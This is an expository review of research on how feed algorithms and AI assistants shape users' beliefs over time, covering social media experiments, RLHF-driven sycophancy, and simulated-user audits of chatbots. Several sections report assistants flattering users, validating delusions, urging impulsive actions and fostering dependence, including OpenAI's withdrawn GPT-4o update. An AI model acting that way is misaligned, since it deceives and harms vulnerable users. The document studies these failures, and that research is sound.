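Researchers can also run experiments without a company's help. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and manipulated its recommendations to create filter bubbles and rabbit holes. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, the recommendations substantially changed what people watched but had little effect on their views about policy. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering the survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. This is a reasonable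 test of whether a few partisan videos immediately change a viewer's mind, but it doesn't show what months of them would do.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how much hostile political content people saw in their X feeds. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved posts with at least four of these features down the feed for one group and added more such posts for another. Each group had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed. The study ran for three days without changes and then seven days with them, and 1,256 people completed the final survey.

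People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Most participants did not notice any change to their feeds, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. However, the final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The changes in anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling were not detectable in that survey.

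*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook and Reddit as well as X, over six months around the 2024 election. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, such as promoting constructive posts or news from credible sources. Together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between participants' ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, as they felt slightly warmer toward the other side and slightly cooler toward their own.

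The extension worked only on desktop computers, but people do most of their scrolling on phones, so changing the feed across a whole platform might have a larger effect. The loss of participants is a greater concern. The researchers received 16,823 responses to the first survey and 3,739 to the last. They found no sign that dropout rates differed across the groups, but people who stayed for six months may still react differently from those who left.

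The experiments with browser extensions tested rankings that researchers had designed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking that X used in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without the company's cooperation. They recruited active users in the United States, recorded which feed each person already used, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

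Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed made opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching existing users of the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party loyalty.

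### What a null result rules out

A null result means that researchers could not distinguish an effect from zero. How much it rules out depends on the range of effects that fit the data, usually reported as a 95% confidence interval. The table gives these ranges for several experiments. For Nyhan and colleagues, it uses their "equivalence bounds", which serve the same purpose. The interval for switching the algorithm off was calculated from the published estimate and p-value.

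| Experiment | Outcome | Estimate | Range that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues, fewer like-minded posts | Voting and candidate ratings in line with own ideology | +0.056 standard deviations | 0.001 to 0.111 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched on | Conservative views on policy and news | +0.12 standard deviations | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched off | Conservative views on policy and news | +0.02 standard deviations | −0.03 to 0.06 |
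| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | Warmth toward the other party | +2.1 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | Warmth toward the other party | −2.5 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

The first row counts as a null result because the estimate was not significant after the researchers adjusted for testing several outcomes. The result is still compatible with an effect of about 0.11 standard deviations, almost as large as the political effect of X's algorithm that Gauthier and colleagues reported. The estimate was also in an unexpected direction, since people who saw fewer like-minded posts voted slightly more in line with their ideology.

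Across all eight outcomes, Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. If people rated their support for a nuclear power station from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2, an effect of 0.12 would be an average shift of 0.24 points. Everyone might have moved by that amount, which would hardly matter to any of them, or 8% of people might have moved by three points while the rest didn't move. An experiment that cannot detect an average shift of this size would miss both. The subgroup tests would help in the second case only if the 8% shared a trait the researchers had measured, such as age or ideology.

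Some of the disagreement between the studies is more likely to come from differences in what the experiments changed than from insufficient precision. Nyhan and colleagues calculated that they could have detected an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations, which is less than the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found. But their Facebook experiment, which moved like-minded sources down the feed, reduced uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, whereas Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile political posts by 91%. If hostility is what polarizes people, the Facebook experiment barely reduced their exposure to it.

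An experiment lasting a few months also cannot measure the effects of years of earlier use. Nyhan and colleagues note that their participants' earlier use of Facebook may have shaped their attitudes before the experiment began. If so, both groups started with the same accumulated effect, and comparing them would not reveal it. The researchers found no difference in results between people who had joined Facebook earlier and those who had joined later, but even the newer members were not new to social media.

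Small effects also may not keep adding up. Six months of altered feeds in Stray and colleagues' experiment shifted thermometer ratings less than one week did in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. The two teams altered feeds in different ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it doesn't support estimating a yearly effect by multiplying a weekly one by 52.

### Why switching an algorithm off need not undo its effects

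The null result for switching off X's algorithm is fairly precise. If switching it off had fully reversed the effect of switching it on, opinions would have moved by about −0.12 standard deviations, which is well outside the range in the table. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely explanation in the accounts people follow.

The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and fewer by news organizations, and it favored conservative posts. Some users who were new to it began following conservative activists. When a user returns to the chronological feed, the algorithm's added posts from accounts the user doesn't follow disappear, but the followed accounts remain. The researchers therefore examined what participants would see in their chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. The share of conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher among people who had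 switched to the algorithm than among those who had not. The researchers found no such change among people who had switched the algorithm off.

This explanation may account for some of Meta's null results, since participants in the chronological-feed experiment kept the friends and pages they had added while using the algorithmic feed. It also fits evidence from deactivation experiments, in which people leave a service and so stop seeing the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment of this kind in which leaving Facebook reduced polarization. But the explanation does not fit every outcome. Switching X's algorithm on did not change affective polarization, so there was no effect that could persist after it was switched off.

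The people who switched the algorithm on also differed from those who switched it off. About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had chosen themselves because the algorithm was the default. They were slightly older and more educated, and they used X more often for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such traits, but users who want more control over their feeds may differ in ways that no survey recorded. A stronger test would switch the algorithm on for people who had never used it, then later switch it off for a random half of them.

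Piccardi and colleagues gave some people more hostile posts and other people fewer, and found nearly equal effects in opposite directions. This does not contradict the previous point, because they did not test whether the effect is reversible by adding hostile posts to someone's feed and then taking them away.

### Designing the same experiment for an assistant

Conversations can leave traces, much as an algorithm does. A user may save instructions, build up a stored memory that shapes later replies, or remember an argument. Taking an assistant away from people who have used it for two years therefore shows only the effect of stopping, and a null result would not prove that the assistant had never influenced them. To measure the effect of starting, researchers need to recruit people who are new to the assistant, or to a feature such as memory, and follow them for much longer than seven weeks.

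What an audit measures matters as much as how long it runs. On X, opinions about current events moved but party loyalty did not, perhaps because people had held their loyalties for much longer. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a controlled experiment with about 1,500 participants in which simple changes to how posts were selected and ranked affected the beliefs people formed. An audit that asked only about party loyalty could miss an assistant's influence on a question the user had never considered, such as whether a particular reactor design is safe. Reporting how many people changed their views by a large amount, and recruiting enough heavy users to study them separately, would help reveal effects that don't show up in an average.

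A trial that compares an assistant with and without memory also needs a record of what the company changed during the trial. Bagchi and colleagues note that researchers register their plans in advance, while platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. An auditor cannot make a company register its changes, but can ask both versions of the assistant the same questions every day and store the replies. If the replies shift abruptly in the fifth week, the auditor can compare participants' answers from before and after the shift instead of treating the whole trial as a test of one system.

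## Three views of what assistants do to people over time

Researchers disagree about what a long trial of an assistant would find. Some expect small influences to add up and eventually do harm. Others expect little change on average and think alarming patterns mostly reflect who uses assistants heavily, and why. A third group thinks the direction of influence depends on how companies design their assistants. Many researchers accept parts of more than one view.

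### The case that influence accumulates

One version of this argument starts with how companies train assistants. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies and pick the better one. A second model, the preference model, is trained to predict their choices, and the company adjusts the assistant to produce replies that this model scores highly. If people tend to pick replies that agree with them, the preference model gives agreement higher scores, and the assistant becomes more agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces these steps formally, because earlier work had left it unclear whether the preference model's scores, the optimization toward them, or both caused the increase in agreement.

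Something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new version validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had found its behavior slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

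The loop continues if flattered users come back. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. This gives companies little reason to change the models.

But approval does not always produce worse training. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) generated 360 prompts designed to draw out replies that take over a user's judgment. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each prompt 32 times and used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best answer. This selection did not change the share of such replies much. The researchers point out that the preference model did not discourage them, although Anthropic had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers.

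Training can make an assistant more agreeable to everyone, but that doesn't explain how one person's belief grows. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models that process with a simulated user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then reports one of two pieces of evidence, each with a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, so each report that favors the false claim that vaccines are unsafe multiplies her odds on it by 1.5, and each report against it divides them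 by 1.5.

If the user starts undecided, she becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood once the reports for it outnumber those against it by 12, because her odds of believing it are then 1.5 to the power of 12, or about 130 to 1. Over 100 rounds, this almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with one that was always sycophantic. Limiting the chatbot to true reports made this rarer but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning the user about sycophancy also helped only partly.

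The simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues argue that if even a perfect reasoner is vulnerable, ordinary people must be too. That is a fair point about reasoning, but a careless reasoner who also has a doctor and a skeptical sister to consult may be safer than a perfect one who has only a chatbot. Some users do lose their other sources, though. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe and cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) proposes that chatbots' tendencies and human biases reinforce each other in vulnerable users, strengthening false beliefs and deepening isolation.

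### Why one good experience might lead to another

The accumulation view also covers ordinary users. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that people often receive emotional support from an assistant without seeking it. A worker asks for help with a tense email, complains about a colleague and gets a warm reply. The reply is better than she expected, so next time she is more likely to turn to the assistant than to a friend, who may be asleep, busy or judgmental. Each choice makes returning to people seem harder. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices constrain later ones. They add that companies strengthen the effect when they design assistants to maximize engagement.

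Shi and colleagues' main evidence is a 28-day study in which participants talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Among those assigned to discuss personal matters, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Neither preference changed much among people assigned to impersonal topics. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not match behavior. The result also doesn't establish path dependence, because people who discover a useful new option normally use it more. To establish it, researchers would need to vary people's early experiences, then give everyone the same options and see whether the groups still chose differently months later.

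Sharma and colleagues apply a similar argument to judgment. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered. In one of their examples, a person who values a forest asks an assistant to draft her public comment on a plan to clear it, and the draft misrepresents her position. People who repeatedly act on distorted beliefs or values that aren't their own may end up in circumstances that reflect those distortions, even if each slip seems harmless, much as some people lose themselves in a relationship for decades.

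Small errors add up fully only if they all point the same way, as they might if an assistant always leans toward what the user already thinks. If 100 errors of equal size point in random directions, they mostly cancel out, and the typical total is only about 10 times the size of one error. Sharma and colleagues could not observe whether errors accumulated, because privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations. They call for studies that follow users across sessions.

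Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, suggests that an assistant's replies can come to depend more on past exchanges and less on the user's current message, even as the assistant seems more attuned to the user. Yao illustrates this with an imagined scene and presents no data. If the idea is right, users may not notice the change, and satisfaction ratings would not reveal it.

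### The case that average effects are small

In *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, and his colleague Sacha Altay doubt that AI will change many minds. They write about elections rather than dependence, but many of their reasons apply to persuasion in general. People who encounter new information tend to adjust their views slightly, and the change rarely lasts. People also trust their own intuitions and experience over what others tell them. A meta-analysis covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries found that people are good at telling true news from false, and that they more often doubt true news than believe false news.

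Simon and Altay argue that an assistant's influence may stay small even if it is repeated every day. They cite an experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. They also stress that users have other sources of information. Friends and relatives often get things wrong, and most people cope without dramatically changing their political views.

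Simon and Altay also do not expect emotional closeness to make an assistant much more persuasive. There is limited evidence that people change their politics to match a long-term partner's, and couples mostly agree because they chose partners who already shared their views. If partners rarely persuade each other, they question why an AI companion would do better.

They also argue that demand explains much of who sees misinformation, since the people most susceptible to it seek it out. A similar argument applies to heavy use of assistants. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) cites research finding that people with weaker social networks are more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, so isolation may be a confounder. In a survey reported in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), more intense chatbot use was associated with higher well-being overall, but use for companionship was associated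 with lower well-being. This suggests that the reason for use matters as well as the amount, though the survey cannot show whether companionship use lowers well-being or lower well-being leads people to seek companionship.

Elections are a hard test of persuasion because party loyalties seem harder to change than newer opinions, as in the experiment on X's feed. Political ads also arrive uninvited, whereas users choose what to ask an assistant. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with chatbots can change opinions. But in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that researchers paid the participants in such experiments, and that people elsewhere can avoid or discount information they dislike. This argument is weaker for people who consult an assistant every day without being paid.

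The comparison with couples also allows for influence through reinforcement. Simon and Altay think an AI companion would probably adopt its user's views and reinforce them, which they call potentially problematic but already common in social life. If that reinforcement keeps a user from changing her mind, the companion has still influenced her.

As with recommenders, a small average effect may hide harm to a few people. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in only 0.076% of conversations, but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

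### The case that design decides the direction

Influence can be good for people. Simon and Altay cite experiments in which talking to a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories and worries about the HPV vaccine. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) describes research by Guingrich and Graziano on users of the companion chatbot Replika. Users who considered it more humanlike saw the technology more positively, which in turn benefited their mood, self-esteem and relationships with family and friends. The same paper warns that companions can take time away from other people and lead users to expect endless patience from them. Two randomized trials that Sharma and colleagues cite found no lasting benefit to well-being.

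On the design view, companies largely choose which kind of influence their assistants have. OpenAI wrote that the choice and weighting of reward signals shape a model's behavior. Its April 2025 update illustrates this, because the same product became more sycophantic when the company changed its training, and OpenAI could restore the earlier version within days. OpenAI also accepted responsibility for interpreting user feedback correctly. Cheng and colleagues, who emphasize the harms of sycophancy, also trace those harms to design and engineering choices. Kirk and colleagues, whom Sharma and colleagues cite, argue that developers should take into account the psychological relationship that forms between an assistant and its user.

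People who agree that design matters can still disagree about which design is best. Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit what assistants remember between emotionally supportive conversations, because familiarity speeds up attachment. But Sharma and colleagues suggest that an assistant that remembers a user's values might be less likely to distort them.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that companies cannot remove sycophancy by collecting more or better preference data. When people judge which of two replies is better, their choices reflect both quality and agreement with their own views, and the preference model cannot fully separate the two. This is a strong objection to relying on preference comparisons, but companies can also change the training method. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, for example, proposes a way to stop training from increasing agreement while otherwise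 changing the model as little as possible.

Whether companies will make such changes is less certain. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary published on the website LessWrong, criticized OpenAI for not promising to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. Simon and Altay acknowledge that commercial pressure to build engaging companions may defeat efforts to reduce sycophancy.

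Controlling an assistant's behavior also does not fully control its effects. *The AI Amplifier Effect* notes that the same technology has led to very different outcomes for different users. An assistant that can correct false beliefs is not necessarily accurate, either. Simon describes research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which some of the most persuasive models were among the least accurate.

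### Where the views part

The table lists four disputed questions and the answer each view suggests. Some answers are inferences from the arguments above, and individual researchers may not accept every one.

| Question | Influence accumulates | Average effects are small | Design decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do simulations predict how people change? | They can reveal real mechanisms | Poorly, because people have other sources and resist persuasion | Only for designs like the one simulated |
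| Is heavy use a cause or a symptom of problems? | Often both, in a loop | Mostly a symptom | It depends on how the assistant treats vulnerable users |
| Do short-term effects last? | They persist and may grow | They usually fade | It depends on features such as memory and on what the company rewards |
| Do beliefs move at all? | Yes, often further in the direction the user already leaned | Slightly, especially on firmly held views | Yes, toward or away from the truth |

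Answering one question doesn't answer the others. For example, an argument that changes a user's mind one evening may no longer influence her a month later.

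## Whether simulated users can stand in for people

Following people for months is expensive, and it would be unethical to steer someone with psychosis toward a crisis to see how an assistant responds. Many auditors therefore have a language model play the user. This can reveal a good deal about how an assistant treats a particular kind of person, but it is much weaker evidence of how that person would change.

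### How a simulated-user audit works

The auditor writes a persona, which describes the user's traits and what she wants from the conversation. A language model prompted with the persona writes the user's messages, and the assistant under test replies. After several exchanges, another model, called the judge, scores the assistant's replies against a rubric, a list of behaviors with rules for rating them. The auditor then runs the same personas with other assistants and compares the scores.

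Sam Paech's *Spiral-Bench* (2025) used this method to test whether assistants encourage delusions. It has 30 conversations of 20 turns each, on subjects such as conspiracies, AI consciousness and the user's own grand theories. Kimi K2 plays the user. GPT-5 judges the conversations, looking for four protective behaviors, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help, and five risky ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. It rates each instance from 1 to 3, and a weighted average gives a safety score from 0 to 100. At launch, GPT-5 scored 87 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*.

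*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reuses this setup to compare ChatGPT's app with its API, and includes the instructions for the simulated user. Kimi K2 must play a trusting "seeker" who lets the assistant lead her into delusional thinking but doesn't start it. She must never end the conversation and must revive it if it stalls. A simulated user who comes to believe that she controls the weather has followed these instructions, so her belief is not a finding about people. Spiral-Bench scores only the assistant's side of the conversation.

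The choice of persona can also change how an assistant compares with others. Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well in the tests in *AI Induced Psychosis* (Hua, 2025), which used different personas. Hua concluded that the model was susceptible to the particular character Spiral-Bench uses.

### A grid of vulnerable users

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used their framework, SIM-VAIL, to simulate 30 user profiles. Each profile combines one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. Each profile had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, and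 two Claude models judged the replies on 13 mental-health risks.

The main measure, "concerning behavior", runs from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Mentally healthy users with the same six aims drew less concerning replies. Among the chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Because Claude models had simulated the users and judged the replies, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9. That is still lower than any other chatbot's original score, but the researchers did not retest the others, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

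To validate the judge, 27 clinicians provided 488 ratings of individual exchanges. Their ratings of concerning behavior correlated with the judge's at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians who rated the same exchange. The judge therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement was not strong in either case. Kirgis and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.41 between two research assistants who graded their conversations. A judge can apply a rubric consistently even when people disagree about what counts as a bad reply.

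In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, concerning behavior increased as conversations went on. The simulated user was instructed to try to draw out failures, and the conversation ended once it succeeded, so some of the increase may come from its persistence. The scores also don't measure how often real patients receive such replies. A deliberate search for failures cannot establish a minimum rate for ordinary conversations, although Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor".

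In one experiment, the researchers made two copies of each simulated conversation at the first reply that scored 7 or more. They replaced that reply with a calmer one in one copy, then let both continue. Over the next five turns, concerning behavior was about 0.4 points lower in the copy with the calmer reply, and the gap did not clearly shrink. A simulation can run both histories, but with a human user only one could happen, as Holland pointed out. The experiment is good evidence about how an assistant's earlier replies affect its later ones.

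### Longer histories and real ones

A ten-turn conversation is closer to one evening of use than to a year. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) contains 2,400 histories of 10 to 50 sessions, with at least a simulated day between sessions. Trained annotators wrote 40% of the histories and a language model generated the rest. In some sessions, the user's opinion stays the same, changes because of new evidence or contradicts what she said before. In others, she faces pressure without new evidence. Annotators recorded her stance after each session on scales from −1 to +1.

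Myakala and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimate a user's stance from a transcript. They scored how well the estimates followed changes in stance based on evidence and how well they resisted drift when there was no evidence. With access to five earlier sessions as well, GPT-4o scored 0.83 on the first measure and 0.61 on the second, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. This access improved the first score by 0.09 on average but hardly changed the second.

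Myakala and colleagues conclude that models in use already reinforce their users' beliefs over time. Their test, BeliefShift, can't show this, because they fixed every session in advance and nothing a tested model wrote could affect the user. The formula for scoring resistance to drift is also flawed. It multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the change in the user's true stance, so any model gets a perfect score if the user's stance doesn't change. BeliefShift is more useful for testing whether a model can keep track of a user who changes her mind.

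*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm from using chatbots. The researchers selected 589 stretches of up to 20 messages, each showing at least one of 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings. At each user message, the tested model reads the real conversation up to that point and writes a reply. A judge scores the reply, and the test moves on to the next message in the original conversation. The table gives the share of replies that showed each kind of behavior.

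| Behavior | Original replies, mostly GPT-4o | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Claiming a relationship | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-4o did much better when the researchers tested it again, although it was largely the same model. They had chosen conversations in which it behaved badly, and a model that behaves badly half the time will look better when it is retested only on those conversations. The original app may also have used memory or instructions that the test left out. The fairer comparison is therefore between the last two columns, where GPT-5.4 still shows a large improvement.

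Conversation length mattered too. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Audits that stop after 10 or 20 turns may miss this kind of deterioration.

Replaying real messages tests every model on the same real user, but she can't respond to the new model. If GPT-5.4 had questioned her delusion at the start, she might never have written the messages that follow.

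### When the two arms contain different people

These audits measure how an assistant or model behaves under conditions that other researchers can repeat. Some researchers also ask the simulated user what she thinks after the conversation, then treat the difference in her answers between two assistants as an effect on users. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that this comparison is closer to an observational study, in which different kinds of people end up with different treatments, even though using the same persona with both assistants makes it look like an ideal randomized trial.

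A persona leaves most of a person's traits unstated, and a language model fills them in with whatever fits the rest of the text, including the treatment. In Lin and colleagues' example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may write him as a serious athlete. If the coach speaks more generally, the model may write him as less active. If the less active man reports greater satisfaction, his coach may be better, or he may simply be easier to please.

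A real man's athletic history would be the same whichever coach he met. But the model simulating him learned from data in which athletes are more likely to seek out technical coaches, so if the coach is technical, the model is more likely to simulate an athlete. Lin and colleagues call this "user drift". It differs from belief drift because the model has switched to simulating a different person instead of changing the same person's beliefs.

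They express the problem with two equations. Let A be the treatment, L the traits stated in the persona, X all the traits a person has, and Y the outcome. In a randomized trial, the average outcome of treatment a for people who fit the persona is:

E[Y(a) | L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] · P(X | L) dX

In words, this takes the average outcome for each kind of person, multiplies it by that kind's share of the population, and adds up the results. The shares, P(X | L), are the same in both arms because chance decided who received which treatment. A simulation produces something else, which is equation (2) in the paper:

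E[Y | A = a, L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] · P(X | A = a, L) dX

Because the shares now depend on the treatment, the difference between the two arms' averages combines the effect of the treatment with the effect of having different people in each arm.

Suppose an auditor compares an assistant that has memory with one that doesn't. There are two kinds of user, and memory makes no difference to either: susceptible users shift their opinion by 1.0 point with either assistant, and resistant users shift by 0.2. When the assistant recalls earlier confidences, the simulating model tends to infer a more trusting user, so 60% of users in the memory arm are susceptible, compared with 40% in the other arm. The average shifts are:

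with memory: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

without memory: 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52

The auditor would report that memory adds 0.16 points of influence, although its true effect is zero. Running more conversations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. User drift can also hide a real effect if the users in the arm with the more influential assistant happen to be more resistant.

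### Detecting and reducing user drift

Lin and colleagues use a negative control outcome, a method from epidemiology, to detect the problem. This is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but that depends on the same hidden traits as the main outcome. For example, an auditor can ask simulated users about their race or citizenship after the conversation. Talking to an assistant doesn't change either, so a difference between the arms suggests that they contain different people.

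The researchers measure this difference with the total variation distance (TVD). If Z is the answer to the control question, then for each persona:

TVD = ½ × sum over all answers z of |P(Z = z | A = 1, L) − P(Z = z | A = 0, L)|

A distance of 0 means the answers have the same distribution in both arms, and a distance of 1 means the two distributions don't overlap. If the auditor in the memory example could observe susceptibility directly, the distance would be ½ × (|0.6 − 0.4| + |0.4 − 0.6|) = 0.2.

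The distance alone does not determine the size of the error. In this example the error is 0.16, which is 0.2 multiplied by 0.8, the gap between the shifts of susceptible and resistant users. If both groups shifted equally, the same distance would cause no error. If the auditor asked about citizenship, which may have nothing to do with susceptibility, the distance could be zero while the false effect remained 0.16.

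Lin and colleagues tested six models. In one experiment, simulated users read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then rated the importance of reducing illegal immigration. In two others, simulated users talked to an assistant that praised or criticized a book or film, then rated how likely they were to read or watch it. Most tests used 100 personas, which initially specified only age and sex, with each persona run 30 times in each arm.

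The answers to the control questions often differed substantially between the arms. The researchers note that some difference is inevitable, because TVD cannot fall below zero and so chance always raises it. For a trait that is evenly split in both arms, chance alone would give an average distance of about 0.10 with 30 runs per arm, and about 0.25 with five, the number used for Gemini 3 Flash. Small distances are therefore not evidence of drift. In the film experiment, the two smallest and oldest models showed very little drift, perhaps because they are worse at inferring a person from context. If so, more capable models may make the problem worse.

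The proposed remedy is to state more of the traits in advance. After a conversation, the researchers ask the simulated user further questions, such as how many books she reads a year. They pool her answers from both arms, pick one at random and add it to the persona. Then they restart both arms and repeat this until the distance is small enough. In the memory example, half of the new personas would be susceptible and half resistant. Each would go into both arms, so both averages would be 0.6 and the false effect would disappear.

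In practice the remedy worked for many models but not all. In the immigration experiment, the distance generally fell as the personas became more detailed. For several models, though, adding region, income, education and marital status made the arms less alike, before religion and questions specific to the topic brought them closer together. Auditors often define personas by general demographic traits like those four. In the conversations about books and films, the distance fell clearly for some models and hardly changed for others, particularly GPT-OSS-20B.

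The estimated treatment effects also changed over the first few rounds and then leveled off, as one would expect if drift had distorted the early estimates. But a stable estimate can still be wrong. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to remove all bias, and they did not run the same experiments on people to find the true effects. The distance may also have fallen partly because more detailed personas give more uniform answers, which leaves less room for chance differences.

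Some of the control questions are also debatable. A real person who has just read a warning about border security might change their answers about political ideology and the priority of dealing with terrorism too. Questions about race and citizenship are safer, but for some models they barely showed the drift. An auditor needs a trait that is closely related to how people respond to the assistant and that the assistant cannot change. For a study of dependence, the number of close friends a user had before the first conversation might qualify.

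### Running the same trial on people

A simulation can look realistic and still get effects wrong, although researchers often defend simulations by showing that they look realistic. The clinicians in the SIM-VAIL study rated the simulated exchanges 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and called only 1% clearly artificial. These ratings support using the simulations to test how a chatbot replies, but they provide little evidence about whether the simulations get effects right. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) measured realism and the accuracy of estimated effects in the same simulations and found that the rank correlation between them across countries was near zero. Choosing prompts to make the answers more realistic could make the estimated effects less accurate.

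A simulation can match the average shift in people's opinions but misjudge the effect of memory, or do the reverse. Suppose that in a human trial, opinions shift by 0.30 points with memory and 0.10 without it, so memory adds 0.20. A simulation with shifts of 0.21 and 0.19 would match the human average of 0.20 but put the effect of memory at 0.02. In another, with shifts of 0.90 and 0.70, the simulated users would be far too easily swayed, but the effect of memory would be right.

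To tell them apart, researchers can run the same experiment on people and on their simulated counterparts. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes several versions of this test, which compare the direction, statistical significance or size of the effects. The results so far are mixed. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in dozens of published psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interaction effects, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Whether memory affects lonely users more than others is a question about an interaction effect. Models also often produced larger effects than people did, or effects where the original study had found none.

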